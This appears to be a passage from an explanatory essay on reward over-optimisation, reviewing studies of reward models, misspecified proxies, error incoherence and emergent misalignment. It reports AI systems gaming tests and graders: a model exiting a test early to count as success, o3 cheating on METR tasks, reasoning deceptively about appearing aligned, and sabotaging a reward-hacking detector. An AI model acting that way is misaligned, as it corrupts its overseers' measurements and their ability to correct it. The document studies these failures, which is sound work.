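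Normally distributed noise in the proxy would shrink the gain in the gold score, but it would not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then on average 1 point above average on the gold score, and a reply that scores 10 points above is on average 5 points above. Heavy-tailed noise could do more damage, but Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

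In these experiments, a KL penalty, which developers might use to prevent the decline, only stopped the model earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model, in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments of the replies as the gold standard and found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the decline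 and may have made it worse.

### More comparisons, and fresh ones

Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data improved the gold score, but they could not find a simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a law. In their model, the gold rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The comparisons cover only some of these replies, and only a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward satisfies

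gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the bound that depends on K comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM replies, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal variables grows only with the square root of log(2pM).

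If every reply is relevant, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ. Doubling the 3.9σ limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons. Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about 7.6 with a thousand comparisons, or about 14.5 with a million, gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could support. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. Under both formulas, each additional comparison raises the score by less than the one before.

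This law limits the gain but doesn't predict how far the gold score falls after the peak. The experiments also selected among replies a model had already written, instead of training the model by reinforcement learning.

Fresh comparisons may help more than a larger number of old ones. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided the same total distance into k rounds and fitted a new reward model for each. The formula for reinforcement learning gains a term, βd log k, which moves the peak k times as far out, so with four rounds the language model could move four times as far before its gold score began to fall. They didn't run this experiment, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The result can't hold for very large k. But it gives some support to having an overseer keep judging new behaviour, rather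 than relying on a single reward model fitted to her earlier judgements.

None of these curves account for the overseer's mistakes, because the experiments treat the gold model as always right. A reply that flatters the overseer into a high rating would count as a good reply. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

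### More capable agents

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy's errors noticeably sooner. It started with better replies and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and writing a single reply gives even a more capable model few ways to exploit errors in the reward.

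Agents that act in an environment have more scope to exploit a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies across four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured the right concept in the wrong way, such as scoring traffic by average speed instead of commuting time, or measured it in only part of the environment. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the size of the neural network, the training time, and how precisely the agent could observe and act.

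Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its capability increased, which the researchers call a *phase transition*.

One transition occurred where cars merge onto a motorway. Smaller networks let their car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road to keep the motorway clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging slows all 20 cars to 20 metres per second, while blocking the slip road lets 19 of them drive at 30. Blocking then raises the average speed, which is the proxy, from 20 to 28.5 metres per second, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

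The damage here appears in a jump, unlike in Gao and colleagues' curves. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and no decline to extrapolate. Such a jump can occur when a hack raises the reward only if the agent carries it out completely, since half-blocking the road adds nothing. Similarly, in the MONA camera experiment, blocking the camera was worthwhile only once the agent had a long enough horizon.

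These experiments used small networks in simulators. The four proxies that did no damage matter as much as the five that did. No experiment with current language models is as well controlled, because capability, training data and the number of exploitable tasks tend to change together. That may be why studies disagree about whether more capable language models hack their rewards more often.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

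Whether failures become catastrophic may depend on how consistent they are. An agent that always pursues the same wrong goal can build on its earlier steps, while one that fails differently each time mostly gets in its own way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should order 100 parts. If it orders 110 every time, the squared error is 100, all from bias, and the incoherence is 0. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the squared error is still 100, but the average order is correct, so all the error comes from variance and the incoherence is 1.

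Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and safety, running each model at least 30 times on most questions. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent than those with less, though about as accurate.

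As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a simple optimiser step by step. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

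They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports Grace's doubt that trained systems will be relentless maximisers. It would also weaken the premise that people cannot correct a powerful system's mistakes, since a system that fails at random has no consistent reason to resist correction. But an accident can still be irreversible. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

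Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose better training cuts bias² from 60 to 3 and variance from 40 to 7. The total error falls from 100 to 10, but incoherence rises from 40% to 70%.

The tasks in this study also had reliable answers, which matters more for flawed rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where the objective is poor, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as models become more capable, because capability reduces variance and the first part but not the second. Reward hacking already looks like this kind of consistent error, since o3 tried to cheat on one of METR's tasks just as often when asked not to.

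### A narrow flaw that spreads

The experiments so far measure damage where the reward was wrong, but training on a narrow fault can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it recommended dangerous actions or declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

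A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but this time the user requested it for a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. Training plausibly reinforced the kind of character that would secretly give a user dangerous code, which the model then played in other situations.

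This was fine-tuning on chosen examples, with no reward to hack. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of whether the same thing happens when a model discovers hacks during reinforcement learning. The researchers first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. Then they trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were known to be open to these hacks. One hack made a test program exit early in a way that counted as success.

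When the model learned to hack, its scores on evaluations of broader misalignment worsened, although the training had rewarded only passing the tests. About half of its responses to questions about its goals contained deceptive reasoning about appearing aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the misalignment remained in some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*, worked better. As with the security class, giving permission reduced the broader misalignment, here by 75 to 90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

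This result casts some doubt on the claim that errors in approval are mild. An overseer who unknowingly approves a hack rewards the model for something it can predict she would reject if she noticed. That is closer to the training in which misbehavior spread than to the inoculated version. But an overseer who rates actions can withdraw her approval once she notices the hack, whereas Anthropic deliberately left the hacks available. The experiments don't show how many such mistakes would cause this effect in ordinary training.

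Repairs can also hide the damage. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, describes repaired models that looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests but often became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to test for this.

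### More varied training

Developers usually want varied training, so that a model learns general skills instead of tricks that work on one kind of task. But working out what the grader rewards is also a general skill. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. They suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, because tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward.

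*Physics of RL*, a blog post that analyses a toy model, explains how variety in training environments could favour reasoning about the grader. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 rounds of training. If she divides them among ten environments, each gets 1,000 rounds, which may be plenty for a model to learn what works there. With 1,000 environments, each gets only ten rounds, so habits specific to one environment hardly have time to develop. But reasoning about the grader can earn reward in all of them, so it is reinforced throughout training.

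In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. If its starting frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary above which it takes over is nearly a straight line. So each time the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to take over increases by a roughly constant factor.

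*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general theory. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, quantifies the pressures that make a trait, such as politeness or thinking about the grader, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods, which gives the argument that variety favours reward-seeking a firmer basis than a toy model could.

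The prediction is about the advantage of reward-seeking over other general strategies. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. Careful reasoning about what the user asked for is general too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where the two lead to different actions and the wrong action earns more reward. More variety should therefore be less dangerous if the rewards are accurate, and more dangerous if many environments have flaws of their own.

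Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model that wants reward will score well in training, but so will a model that wants something else and recognises that scoring well helps. Reward-seeking is therefore one of several fitness-seeking motives, and the post describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting as one way to help a well-aligned model score about as highly as models with these motives.

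What the model is like before reinforcement learning may settle which strategy wins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies whatever way of thinking is already common. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a model solves the task honestly in 30% of attempts, succeeds by thinking about the grader in 3%, and fails in the other 67%. Both successful strategies earn 1 point and failure earns 0, so the average is 0.33. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the score that determines each strategy's probability rises in proportion to

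probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward).

The push toward honest work is 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.20, and the push toward thinking about the grader is 0.03 × 0.67, or 0.02. Honest work gets ten times the push, although both strategies earn the same reward. If the model had started at 3% for honest work and 30% for thinking about the grader, thinking about the grader would have got the larger push. This gives developers a reason to improve a model's character before reinforcement learning begins, but an early lead for honest work may not last if the grader regularly rewards hacks more.

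The evidence from open models is less worrying than the result for o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce that result with Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Teaching the model what its grader and another authority liked didn't produce the same growing preference for the grader.

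The negative result in Olmo doesn't overturn the positive result in o3. OpenAI's training of o3 may have been longer, more varied or easier to exploit, or the effect may appear only in models that are better at reasoning about their graders. Comparing training runs that differ only in variety would test the theory much better than comparing o3 with Olmo.

### From experiments to deployed agents

Damage is easiest to forecast when it grows gradually. Gao and colleagues could predict the effect of searching 60,000 replies from searches of up to 1,000 because the model, the reward and the method stayed the same. The same forecast would not have worked for reinforcement learning, which moves the model much further from its starting point for the same gain in reward. Their curves also would not have predicted the car that stopped on the slip road, because there a larger network did something that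 smaller ones had not done. When a flaw spreads to other tasks, even an accurate forecast of how often the model will hack its reward is little help in predicting what it will do there.

None of these experiments measures a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control. The fitted curves have no lower limit, so extending them can give arbitrarily negative gold scores, but a gold score of −5 only means that a reward model rates the replies very badly. The true reward in the traffic simulator has a similar limitation, because the researchers can restart the simulation however low the reward falls.

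Rates of reward hacking in current models don't fill this gap. METR's 80% figure for o3, for example, comes from a single task. METR's tests and Gui's are good evidence that hacking still happens in current models, not only in the simple systems where researchers first saw it. But they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work, where most tasks may offer nothing to exploit.

Incidents with deployed agents can reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in tests. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it 99% of the time, while a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily. But incident reports rarely include the number of tasks that went well. A growing number of incidents could mean that agents are becoming less safe, that people are using them more, or that developers are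 looking harder.

The harm from each hack also depends on what the agent has permission to do and how quickly people notice. A constant rate of hacking can do more damage every year if developers give agents more access, and the damage can fall even as the rate rises if they catch hacks sooner.

To learn about irreversible harm, researchers would have to give an agent with a flawed reward a way to interfere with its own correction, then vary its capability and record when they could no longer undo what it did. Anthropic's sabotage test comes closest, but the researchers set up the task themselves and could still inspect the model's work, retrain it or switch it off.
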